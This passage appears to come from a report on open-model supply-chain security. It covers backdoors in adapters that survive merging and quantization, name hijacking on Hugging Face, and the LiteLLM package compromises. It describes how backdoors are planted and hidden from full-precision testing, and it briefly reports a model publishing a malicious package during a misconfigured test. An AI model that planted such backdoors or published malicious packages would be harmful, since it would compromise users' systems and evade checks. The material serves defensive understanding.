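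Permanently adding the adapter's changes to the base model's weights makes no real difference to the backdoor, because the software does the same addition when it loads the two separately. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* confirmed this with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose backdoor still worked after the merge. The trigger was "summarize today's meetings", a request an office worker might make every morning. The combined model is harder to investigate because nobody can remove the adapter and compare the model with and without it.

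Hobbyists also load several adapters at once. *LoRATK* (Liu et al., 2025) reports that an attacker can train one malicious adapter and combine it, without further training, with many useful ones made by other people. Each combination stayed useful and kept the backdoor, so an attacker can publish dozens of attractive adapters after training one malicious adapter.

Merging two different models is more likely to do damage to a backdoor. Write W for the base model's weights, A for the changes made by an attacker and B for those made by an honest fine-tuner. The plain average of their two models is:

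½(W + A) + ½(W + B) = W + ½A + ½B

Averaging the weights of two models makes the attacker's changes half as strong, and averaging five would make them a fifth as strong. Arora and colleagues found in 2024 that merging a backdoored model with others cut the attack success rate by about three-quarters on average, and they proposed merging as a defence. Merging also dilutes the honest fine-tuner's changes, but the base model already has most of the abilities the merged model needs for ordinary work.

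An attacker can design a backdoor to survive merging. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), Yuan and colleagues built a malicious model that passed its backdoor on when merged with other language models, and the merged models still performed well. Merging therefore offers some protection against a backdoor designed for a single model, but much less against one designed to survive merging.

A well-trained backdoor doesn't depend on exact weight values, so ordinary quantization should leave it mostly intact. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested this on image classifiers with BadNets-style backdoors, and attack success stayed above 99% at 8 bits and above 90% at 4. Language models may differ, but ProjectDiscovery's staff trained their backdoor on a 4-bit copy of the base model, and it still worked when they ran it at 16 bits.

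Rounding also lets an attacker hide a behaviour from anyone who tests only the full-precision model. If a format stores every weight between 0.25 and 0.75 as 0.5, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 become identical after quantization, even though they may produce different answers beforehand. An attacker can look for weights that produce a well-behaved model at full precision but a badly behaved one after rounding. Egashira and colleagues first did this with simpler formats in 2024, and extended it to GGUF formats in *Mind the Gap* (2025). In the strongest case, the quantized models wrote insecure code 88.7 percentage points more often than the full-precision ones.

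This attack needs no trigger phrase, because quantization itself activates the malicious behavior. The volunteer who converts the model may be honest, and tests of the full-precision original would not reveal the sabotage. The earlier study found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing could disrupt the attack, because some of the carefully placed weights then round to different values.

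### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

In all these experiments somebody knows the backdoor is there, an advantage a real investigator lacks. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek-R1 that show what an investigation looks like without that knowledge.

CrowdStrike wanted to know whether politically sensitive words made R1 write worse code. It ran the full open-weight model itself, so that filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the surrounding description, some of which mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, and ran each combination five times:

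50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 answers

When the prompt contained no such words, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When it said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. References to Uyghurs or to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, could also make the code worse. In one example, R1 wrote a website for a Uyghur community group without proper login checks. A similar site for a football fan club had less severe flaws.

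This looks a little like a backdoor, since R1 writes worse code when words unrelated to the programming task appear, but the effect is much weaker than in the ProjectDiscovery model. That model went from never attacking to attacking every time, while R1's rate of flawed code rose from 19% to 27.2%. An attacker would find such a weak trigger unreliable, though one who wanted to avoid suspicion might prefer it.

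The Tibet figure is also less certain than it looks. Each version of the description had 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. If the normal rate also came from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once or twice in 120 comparisons. The similar effect across several sensitive subjects is more convincing evidence, because chance gaps would be no more likely on those subjects than on others.

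CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It thought the insecure code was more likely a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model that learns to treat certain groups unfavourably in conversation may carry some of that into its code. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found spillover in the opposite direction. Models they fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Fafuła's abliterated models showed a similar spillover.

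The cause could also be more ordinary. Irrelevant details in a prompt often change a model's answers. Code in the training data that mentions these groups may come disproportionately from small volunteer projects, which tend to be less secure, and the model could have learned that association without anyone intending it.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after planning a complete answer in its reasoning. These refusals are harder to explain by chance or poor examples and probably do come from deliberate training, but they are visible to the user and fit the censorship that Chinese law requires.

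The code alone can't show whether someone planted a flaw, because a planted flaw can be identical to an accidental one. All three kinds of flaw in CodeTracer's tests, such as turning off the check that a website is genuine, are common in code by honest programmers. The training data might show whether somebody had paired sensitive words with bad code, but DeepSeek has published only the weights. Other researchers can use the weights to repeat CrowdStrike's tests.

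### No confirmed case in public use

By the end of November 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that an attacker had planted a backdoor in the weights of a model in ordinary use. PoisonGPT and BadSeek were publicly available for a time, but their makers announced what they had done. The malicious models that JFrog and Düzgün found in November 2026 relied on code, templates and extra data in the files. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, treats poisoned checkpoints as a practical danger to coding agents and discusses what such attacks can do.

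Attackers may not have bothered to put backdoors in the weights, since malicious templates and pickle files are less work. A backdoor in the weights usually takes training and can weaken when someone modifies the model.

Such models may also exist without anyone having recognised them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for them, but the scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). Even a successful scan would leave open the question CrowdStrike faced, whether the behaviour was deliberate. Proving sabotage requires evidence of intent, such as the poisoned training data or a confession.

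## Fake, reused and changing model names

Software usually requests a model by name, so a programmer can check a model's files and still run different ones later. The name may belong to an impostor, or a stranger may take over a genuine name after its owner gives it up. The owner can also change the files under the same name.

### From a name to a set of files

Suppose the university group published the insurer's model as letterlab/claims-summary. When the summarising library requests it, Hugging Face's server looks up the account letterlab and then its repository claims-summary. The library hasn't specified a version, so it gets the newest files and saves them to disk. The next time it loads the model, it checks the server for changes and downloads any new files.

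*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report for the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that account names on the Hub are unique. Nobody can register a second letterlab while the first exists, but anyone can open an account called letter-lab and publish a model called claims-summary there. *TypoSmart* (2025), a study of lookalike names, contrasts these two-part names, made up of an account and a model, with the single names on PyPI, the main site for Python packages. An impostor on the Hub can imitate either part.

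### A copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, which finds and removes personal details in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). Its repository is openai/privacy-filter. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a copy at Open-OSS/privacy-filter (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026).

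The copy's model card repeated OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a start-up script. The script printed fake training messages to look like an ordinary loading program. Meanwhile, a function that appeared to check the files for damage fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The command started a series of downloads that ended with an information stealer, which collected saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots.

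The attack worked only on Windows and failed without an error message on other systems. Users ran the script themselves, so a safe format for the weights would not have protected them. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run it on Windows to wipe the computer and change every password stored there.

The copy reached first place on the Hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says the numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a surname and three digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. The other ten fitted neither pattern.

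HiddenLayer doesn't explain how the attackers raised the download count, but a script could do it, since the Hub counts file requests rather than people. HiddenLayer also doesn't estimate how many computers were infected.

Some of the suspicious accounts also followed an account called anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories on 24 April with nearly the same script. One was called DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and most of the others were named like volunteers' GGUF conversions. Imitating a volunteer may be easier than imitating OpenAI, because conversions from unfamiliar accounts are common.

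Hugging Face removed the Privacy Filter copy after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found that the attackers used the same server as a campaign that used a lookalike package on npm, the main site for JavaScript packages. It says the two campaigns may be linked.

### Fake Qwen2 models

In October 2026 the security company Pluto Security reported a large group of fake Qwen2 models on the Hub that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. One of the most popular contained no neural network, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site.

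*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes another fake, which an independent researcher had found in March. It contained only a 10.2 KB pickle file that gave the attacker control of the computer that opened it. The smallest real Qwen2 model has about half a billion weights and takes up about 1 GB at 16 bits per weight, roughly 100,000 times as much. Anyone who looked at the file size could have spotted the fake, but the Hub's scanners had either reported no problem or not finished. The model had been online for three days and had been downloaded 108 times.

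That repository was called LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, which nobody would type by mistake when looking for Qwen2. A fake can imitate a model through its description or configuration without having a similar name, so checking the spelling of names won't catch fakes like this one.

### Likes, stars and rankings

A user who can't tell which of two repositories is genuine may choose the one with more likes. The Privacy Filter copy shows why this is risky, and attackers can do the same on a much larger scale.

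In late November 2026, JFrog found at least 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, pages for running demonstrations, linked to at least 1,559 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that they advertised cheats and automation tools for the game Roblox. Visitors eventually reached another website with instructions to paste a command into Windows to install the tool. The command instead installed an information stealer.

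The attackers' accounts gave each other about 340,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes:

340,000 ÷ 1,559 ≈ 218 stars per repository

An established account is not much more reassuring. Only 175 accounts hosted the 3,501 pages, and most of those accounts had existed since the previous year. Hugging Face disabled the pages after JFrog reported them, while GitHub was still investigating. JFrog thinks the attackers expected each batch to last only a couple of days and prepared the next one in advance.

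These pages mostly offered game cheats rather than models, and nobody knows how many visitors the stars persuaded. Still, a few hundred stars or likes clearly cost an attacker very little. Fake activity can also put a repository on trending lists, where real people find it and their downloads make it look more popular.

Long use by many companies is better evidence, since some of them would probably have noticed an obvious fault. But download counts don't measure such use.

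A safer way to find a model is to start at the developer's own website and follow its link to the Hub. A link from the model's page to the developer doesn't show that the model is genuine, since the fake Privacy Filter card also linked to OpenAI's documents. In 2024 the security company Protect AI described an account whose name, facebook-llama, suggested Meta and whose models contained hidden code. Hugging Face can also verify organisations. A verification mark can help someone who visits the page, but software that downloads a model by name doesn't check for one.

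### Counting lookalike models

In 2025 researchers in China published the first large study of lookalike names on the Hub. They compared 1,020,755 models with the 100 most downloaded ones and identified 1,574 as potentially malicious because they appeared to imitate a popular model's name. About 10.4% of these also had suspicious or harmful features:

1,574 × 0.104 ≈ 164 models

The first figure is about one model in 650, and the second about one in 6,200. The researchers also found 302 suspicious names among 127,011 organisations, but saw explicit malicious intent in only 4.8% of them.

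Many of the 1,574 models may be harmless, because honest people often give models similar names. The genuine models bert-base-cased and bert-base-uncased differ by two letters, and derivatives usually keep most of the parent's name. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, found that small changes to a name are normal. In a package registry, the same changes would be a warning sign. According to the study, lookalike detectors designed for packages will therefore probably miss attacks that resemble ordinary model variants. A detector that reports every small difference would raise many false alarms.

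The count also leaves out imitations of models below the top 100. OpenAI's Privacy Filter had been public for only a few weeks when attackers copied it. They kept the exact model name and used the account name "Open-OSS", which is four single-letter edits away from "openai", too many for a typing mistake. Open-OSS is a believable name for an OpenAI account, particularly because OpenAI calls its open-weight language models gpt-oss.

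The figure of 164 is a more useful estimate of harmful lookalikes than 1,574, but the true number could be higher or lower. Neither figure measures how often someone downloads a lookalike by mistake.

### Names that strangers can take over

Saraf and Balassiano found that when an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can claim its name. A programmer who copied the correct model name years ago can therefore receive a stranger's model.

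Suppose the university group deletes its letterlab account. The insurer's software can no longer download the model, although machines with a saved copy may keep working. A stranger then registers the same name and publishes a malicious model called claims-summary. Downloads start working again, and the programmer may assume that Hugging Face has fixed a temporary fault.

A move to a new account can hide the change completely. If the group transfers its model to newlab/claims-summary, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so the insurer's software keeps working. The group may then delete the letterlab account because it no longer seems useful. But if a stranger registers that name and publishes a model called claims-summary, the redirect stops and the insurer gets the stranger's files. SC Media points out that this version of the attack may attract less suspicion because the model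 is never unavailable.

Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running AI models. Vertex AI let customers run selected Hub models and put a green tick beside those Google had verified would work. Some of these models belonged to accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the account names and reused the original model name to upload a model containing a reverse shell. When Vertex AI ran it, they gained control of the model's container, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

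The researchers did the same on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they gained the permissions of the service running the model. An attacker could have used those permissions to try to reach other parts of a customer's Azure account. The researchers removed the malicious code after both tests. The tests show that a customer can choose a model from a large company's catalogue and still receive files from a stranger's Hugging Face account.

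The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist and stops customers from deploying them. This blocks the simplest form of the attack, but a scan that looks only for missing accounts could overlook a name that a stranger registered between two scans. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face. The researchers' report, published in September 2025, describes no specific fix by either company and says the risk remains.

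Thousands of open-source projects on GitHub, some of them well known, also used names that a stranger could register. In some cases, the name was a default setting, so a user could download the model without typing its name. Saraf and Balassiano don't report any case of criminals using the technique.

Garrett Calpouzos, a researcher at the software-security company Sonatype, told Hackread that this was "repo-jacking by another name", a problem familiar from other software sites. Some of those sites put a placeholder package under an abandoned name so nobody else can use it. Hugging Face could reserve the names of deleted accounts, although honest newcomers could not use them either. In the meantime, a group that moves its models can protect its users by keeping the old account open.

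### When a model disappears

Withdrawing a model can break software even if nobody takes over the model's name. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the Hub on 29 August 2024, calling this a "planned deprecation" of models and code it no longer actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Researchers at Stanford had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit images. One of them, David Thiel, wanted developers to withdraw models that could still produce images of child abuse.

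The next day dn6, a developer of Hugging Face's image-generation library Diffusers, explained why some programs had stopped working. Many people had a version of the model saved as a single file. Diffusers loaded such files using settings it looked up in Runway's repository, so a user could have all the weights and still get an error. Programs still worked on computers that also had a saved copy of the repository. Other users had to name a different repository in their code.

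The confusion lasted for months. In July 2025 a user called aki0327 was still trying to download the model from Runway's address. The user thought the error was about accepting the licence and asked for access. Someone replied that the repository no longer existed and recommended a copy under another account.

An impostor can exploit this moment because people urgently need a replacement and expect it to have an unfamiliar name. A user with a copy of the original can compare checksums, which are short codes that software calculates from a file's contents. If the checksums match, the files are almost certainly identical. Someone who never had the original needs a checksum from a source they trust.

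### Pinning to an exact version

Pinning a model to one recorded state of its repository protects a programmer against both changes by the owner and a takeover of the name. When she loads the model, she sets "revision" to the state's long identifier, which is calculated from the repository's files and history. If a stranger has taken over the name, the new repository won't contain that state, so the download fails.

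The setting also accepts a branch name or a tag (a label for a version), but the owner can move these to different files, so only the full identifier gives proper protection. If the configuration uses Python code from a second repository, the programmer has to pin that repository separately.

Pinning fixes only the files in the repository. The script in the Privacy Filter copy fetched its command from another website, so the attackers could change what the script did without editing the repository. Someone who had pinned the copy would still have run any new command.

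Pinning also blocks fixes. If the university group finds that its model leaks customers' names and publishes a corrected version, the pinned application will keep using the faulty one. An unpinned application would get the correction at its next update, but it would also get any malicious change, such as Mir2k's poisoned templates.

A careful programmer therefore pins the model but checks regularly for new versions. Before updating, she can see which files have changed and read the differences in the template, configuration and code. For GGUF files, Düzgün's free tool, GGUF Radar, can also make a cleaned copy that keeps the original weights, according to iXBT's *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). If the weights have changed, she has to test the model again.

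A pinned download also fails if the owner deletes the repository. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning a model and then keeping a copy in the company's own storage. This protects the company from later changes on the Hub, but someone has to watch for corrections to the original and update the copy.

The insurer's programmer may not be able to pin the model easily, because the code that loads it is inside the summarising library. Unless the library lets her choose a version, she has to change its code or ask its author to pin the model. She can check the library's documentation to see which model it loads, but Saraf and Balassiano also advise searching the code, including default settings and comments, for model names that a stranger could register.

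## Compromised packages and copied code in the software around models

A pinned model with sound weights and a clean template still needs other people's code to run. The insurer's application relies on the summarising library, on Transformers or an inference engine, and on the many smaller packages they depend on. An attacker who gets malicious code into any of them can steal passwords and customers' letters without touching the model.

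### How an application receives a package nobody chose

Python programmers mostly install packages from PyPI with a program such as pip. Each package lists the other packages it requires. The installer fetches those, then the packages they require, and so on. Packages installed only because another package requires them are called indirect dependencies.

Suppose the author of the summarising library adds an option to use models on other companies' servers. The new version requires an agent framework, and the framework requires LiteLLM, an open-source connector that lets a program send requests to many companies' models through one interface. The chain now looks like this:

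insurer's application → summarising library → agent framework → LiteLLM

The insurer's programmer named only the summarising library, but LiteLLM runs with the same permissions as her own code because Python doesn't restrict packages to their stated purpose.

When a developer installs a framework that uses the `litellm` package, the version of `litellm` she gets depends on how the framework's author wrote the requirement. The installer fetches exactly version 1.80.0 if the requirement is `litellm==1.80.0`, but if it is `litellm>=1.80`, the installer normally fetches the newest version, which may be only minutes old. Library authors often prefer the looser form because a program can't normally combine two libraries that require different exact versions of the same package.

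The programmer can pin every package in the chain, including the indirect ones, with a lock file that records each package's exact version and checksum. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that a library author's lock file protects the author's installations, not those of people who install the library, so she has to make her own.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

People and automated systems install LiteLLM about 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). It is a valuable target for attackers because a program that uses it to connect to several AI services holds the API keys for all of them.

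The attack began in Trivy, an Aqua Security program that searches software for known flaws. Aqua disclosed a break-in on 1 March and replaced its passwords and keys over several days. In a statement in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua said the attackers could have used a key that still worked to steal the new ones. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy.

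LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy automatically, so the malicious scanner could read the secrets on the build machine. These included the tokens (passwords for software) that let LiteLLM's developers publish on PyPI.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They uploaded both directly to PyPI without changing the public source code on GitHub, so reviewing that code would not have revealed the attack. Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package, often with a misleading name, but these versions appeared under the genuine LiteLLM name and came from its genuine publishing account.

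In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, which companies use to route requests to models. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file. Python reads these files every time it starts, and they can contain a line of code. The malicious code then ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment, even one that never used LiteLLM. The insurer's application would have triggered it without sending a request to a hosted model.

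The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys, cryptocurrency wallets and environment variables, where programs commonly keep secrets. It encrypted all this and sent it to the attackers. It also tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines.

A mistake in the malware led to its discovery. The .pth file started a second copy of Python, which read the same file and started a third, and so on until the computer became unusable. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after this happened to him. The attackers also controlled a GitHub account with authority over the project. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the attackers used this account to close the public warning, deface 15 of the organisation's repositories and make 70 private ones public. Hundreds of bots flooded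 the warning's discussion page with comments.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, FutureSearch gives 46 minutes, and PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because its staff handled the removal. By PyPI's timeline, the first complaint arrived 79 minutes after the upload, so if the versions were removed at 11:25, as FutureSearch reports, PyPI acted before anyone had complained.

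The difference also affects the download counts. FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads in its 46 minutes, and PyPI found more than 119,000 over the longer period:

119,000 ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 780 downloads a minute

The normal rate for all versions of LiteLLM is about 1,700 a minute. PyPI estimates from this that 40% to 50% of installations had no pinned version and fetched the newest.

### Exposure through other packages

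FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that require LiteLLM directly, and checked whether each one's version requirement would have allowed the malicious releases.

| Requirement for LiteLLM | Packages | Allowed the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| No version stated | 283 | Yes |
| Minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| Upper limit above 1.82.8 | 383 | Yes |
| Upper limit below 1.82.7 | 74 | No |
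| One exact safe version | 209 | No |

In total, 2,054 packages, or 88%, allowed them. Users of these packages could get the malware through them only by installing or rebuilding software during those few hours without a lock file, so 88% is not the share of users who ran it. But the count leaves out longer dependency chains. In the insurer's case, it would include the agent framework but not the summarising library, although a fresh installation of either could have brought in the malware.

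People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything needed to run it, were safe because the developers had pinned the versions it included.

### Confirmed damage

Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, was the first organisation to confirm publicly that the attack had affected it, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 TB of Mercor's data, including source code and identity documents. Reports that the theft also exposed secret projects of Mercor's customers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, remained unconfirmed.

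In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed an archive of the stolen data. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the archive contained 433,909 files. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 of them to 2,488 corporate internet domains. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he had confirmed with several victims that the data was genuine.

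CloudSEK (2026), another security company, found more than 2,500 potentially affected organisations and said the exposure covered about 434,000 automated software pipelines, which build and test programs. That figure probably overstates the number of separate systems involved. It nearly matches the number of files in Hudson Rock's archive and is more than three times the number of downloads PyPI counted. One machine could have produced many files, since the malware could run each time Python started.

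CloudSEK also stresses that an organisation's appearance in the data doesn't prove that anyone broke into its systems. The theft of secrets from many large companies is well established, but nobody has published a reliable count of how many suffered further harm.

Stolen secrets can still work after the compromised package is removed. According to Xakep's *Компрометация LiteLLM привела к утечке терабайтов учетных данных* (2026), a large American technology company told Beaumont in August that it had replaced all of its secrets long before. He checked the old ones and found that nearly all still worked.

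### When attackers control the release process

Attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM on 21 October 2026. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the break-in to a master key that the company accidentally put in a public repository in May. Staff noticed and hid the key but never revoked it.

On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter a platform where the company's AI agents prepared changes to its code. The agents needed access to GitHub, and the company had given them a token from the organisation owner's account instead of one with limited rights. The attacker copied the token and gained control of every repository.

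LiteLLM normally requires one engineer to start a release and a special account, tied to a device in the office, to approve it. That week the company had let any second engineer approve a release so that it could publish fixes faster. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it, although the owner's token would have been enough to remove the approval rule.

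The malicious version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. It also reached Docker images with movable labels such as "latest", so some people who had been safe in March received it in October. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attacker began testing stolen cloud keys about four and a half hours after the first thefts, partly to see whether they gave access to AI models at the victims' expense.

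In December 2024, attackers also exploited the release process of Ultralytics, which makes a popular Python package for recognising objects in images. A flaw in the automated process let outsiders insert commands, and the attackers used it to publish versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency. The company removed these versions, but within days the attackers published more with an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked.

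*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how users uncovered the Ultralytics attack. Some noticed that the package on PyPI didn't match the source code on GitHub. Developers of other programs that depended on Ultralytics, including the image-generation tool ComfyUI, separately found that their software had started mining cryptocurrency. Mining keeps a processor busy, so people tend to notice it, and the harm mostly ends when they remove the package. The malware in LiteLLM, by contrast, needed only one run to steal keys that the attackers could use months later.

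PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, a feature that lets a project publish through an approved automated process instead of with a long-lived token. FutureSearch argues that this would have prevented the March attack on LiteLLM. At the least, LiteLLM would not have needed to keep a token that could be stolen, and it adopted the feature after the attack. But Trusted Publishers offers little protection once an attacker controls the approved process, as happened in October.

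Users can also wait before installing new versions. PyPI suggests setting the installer to ignore versions less than, for example, three days old, which would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks. Like pinning, this also delays security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them. If everybody waited, fewer people would discover malware by accident, as McMahon did, and researchers who scan new packages would have to find more of it themselves.

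### ShadowMQ and copied code

A project can also pick up a flaw by copying a file from another project. Inference engines often split a large model across several processes or machines, which send messages to each other. Many engines send these messages with a library called ZeroMQ, whose Python version includes a convenient function that receives a message and opens it as a pickle.

Opening the message can run code, as with a pickled model. If an engine uses this function on a network port without checking who sent the message, anyone who can reach the port can take over the server. Accepting only safetensors models would not protect the insurer from this risk, because the pickle is in the network traffic rather than in a model file.

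Oligo Security, which sells tools for monitoring running software, found this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. It then found nearly identical code in the inference engines vLLM and SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, and Modular's Max Server. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ in a November 2025 report.

The evidence of copying is strongest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo says Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News (2025) calls the flaw in Meta's software the root cause, but Oligo doesn't show that vLLM copied a file from Meta. Developers could easily choose ZeroMQ's function, so Meta and vLLM may have made the same mistake independently.

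Dependency lists don't reveal copied code because they list packages, not files. The file that SGLang's developers copied from vLLM is covered by SGLang's name and version number. A tool that compares the insurer's packages with a database of known flaws could warn about an old version of vLLM, but it would miss the same lines in SGLang until someone added a separate entry for SGLang. A component inventory that lists only packages has the same gap.

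Copied code also has to be repaired separately in every project. A fix in vLLM doesn't change SGLang's copy, and SGLang's developers have to learn about the flaw, recognise it in their own version and decide how to remove it. The affected projects chose different solutions:

| Project | Repair by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
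| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender knows a secret key |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with another data format |
| SGLang | Incomplete |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None |

DigiconAsia notes that vLLM's older engine was still vulnerable, so the fix would not have protected anyone who had switched back to it. Nobody had fixed Sarathi-Serve, perhaps because it is a research project, but other developers can still copy code from it.

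Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers in use. It doesn't say how many used the unsafe function, and ZeroMQ has many uses outside AI, so an attacker could probably have taken over far fewer servers. An engine that accepts messages only from the machines it works with is much harder to attack, even if it contains the flaw.

### Known flaws and what developers report

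People who work on AI projects often discuss dependency problems. Nguyen and colleagues collected more than two million posts from the discussion pages of Hugging Face models and related GitHub projects. They trained a small language model to recognise posts about security. Together with the posts they had identified by hand, this gave them a set of 312,868. They then closely read 753 relevant posts from a random sample.

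About 24% of these posts were about the security of dependencies. The most common complaint in this group was that a project used an outdated package with a known vulnerability. Other users asked whether they could trust a stranger's package, or reported that antivirus software had found malware in a dependency. Opening unsafe files, mostly pickles, came up 85 times.

The 24% is a share of security posts, not of AI projects, so it doesn't measure how often projects contain a vulnerable package. Developers may never mention an outdated package that causes no trouble, and many may post about the same well-known flaw. Measuring that rate would require a complete list of each project's dependencies. Even then, a package's known flaw might be in code the project never uses, and the list would leave out code copied into the project.

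Nguyen and colleagues also define security broadly, including accidental failures that make a system unavailable. Their largest group of posts, about 35%, concerns files, frameworks and packages that don't work together. When a model crashes after an update, programmers have a reason to postpone other updates, including those that fix known flaws, even though they may not think of the crash as a security problem.

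Official records cover little of this. Only 320 of the 312,868 posts referred to a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability:

320 ÷ 312,868 ≈ 0.1%

Many of the other posts describe crashes or settings that wouldn't qualify for one. In a manual check, about 13% of the posts the software selected turned out not to concern security. Still, a company that watches only the official database will miss some early warnings. In the Ultralytics case, users were discussing the malicious package on GitHub while the attack was under way.

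Developers usually know what to do about a bad package. Nguyen and colleagues found solutions to dependency problems in about 24% of the posts, most often upgrading, replacing or removing the package. They found far fewer solutions for problems in models (33) and training data (six).

### Packages that agents install

A coding agent can add a package without its user choosing or even noticing it. If the insurer's programmer asks an agent to make the application read scanned letters, the agent may write code that needs a new library, install it and continue until the program works. She sees the finished feature and perhaps a long list of changed files.

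When an agent installs a package, the programmer loses a chance to notice an odd name or ask whether the project needs another package. Programmers rarely read the packages they install themselves, so the agent seldom replaces a thorough review. An agent could read a package before installing it, and faster than a person could, but its user has to ask for that, and the package may contain text meant to mislead the agent.

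Agents also have their own kind of package, called a skill, which contains instructions for a task and often some code. Users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, share skills on a public site called ClawHub. In February 2026 the security company Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had audited were malicious, according to The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026). The malicious skills could steal passwords, give attackers control of a computer, or use the computer to mine cryptocurrency.

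That is about 12% of the skills on the site, a far higher rate than the scan for malicious GGUF models found on the Hugging Face Hub. But Koi attributed 335 of the 341 to a single campaign. Among the remaining 2,522 skills, only six were malicious:

6 ÷ 2,522 ≈ 0.24%

The high overall rate therefore mainly reflects how easily one group could fill a new site with malicious uploads. It also counts skills rather than installations, so it doesn't show how many users were harmed. Installing even one malicious skill can be serious, though, because it runs with the agent's permissions, which in a company may include access to databases, internal networks and cloud accounts.

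An agent can publish a malicious package as well as install one. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a malicious package during a security test the company had misconfigured, and that the package had run on 15 systems. That is small compared with the 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions, but pip installs a package the same way whether a person or a model published it.

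The insurer can limit the damage by running its coding agent in an isolated environment without real passwords or customers' letters, and by giving it a GitHub token that works for only one repository. It can also make the agent ask a programmer before adding a package. That works best if such requests are rare, because a programmer who gets 40 a day will probably start approving them without looking.

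## How far flagged models reach into applications

When a scanner marks a model as unsafe, the Hugging Face Hub shows a warning on the model's page, but a programmer whose code downloads the model by name may never see it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, therefore searched public software for flagged models. They call these models "vulnerable", although a flag doesn't show that a model is malicious. The same researchers collected the developers' posts about security problems.

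### Searching for 16,977 names

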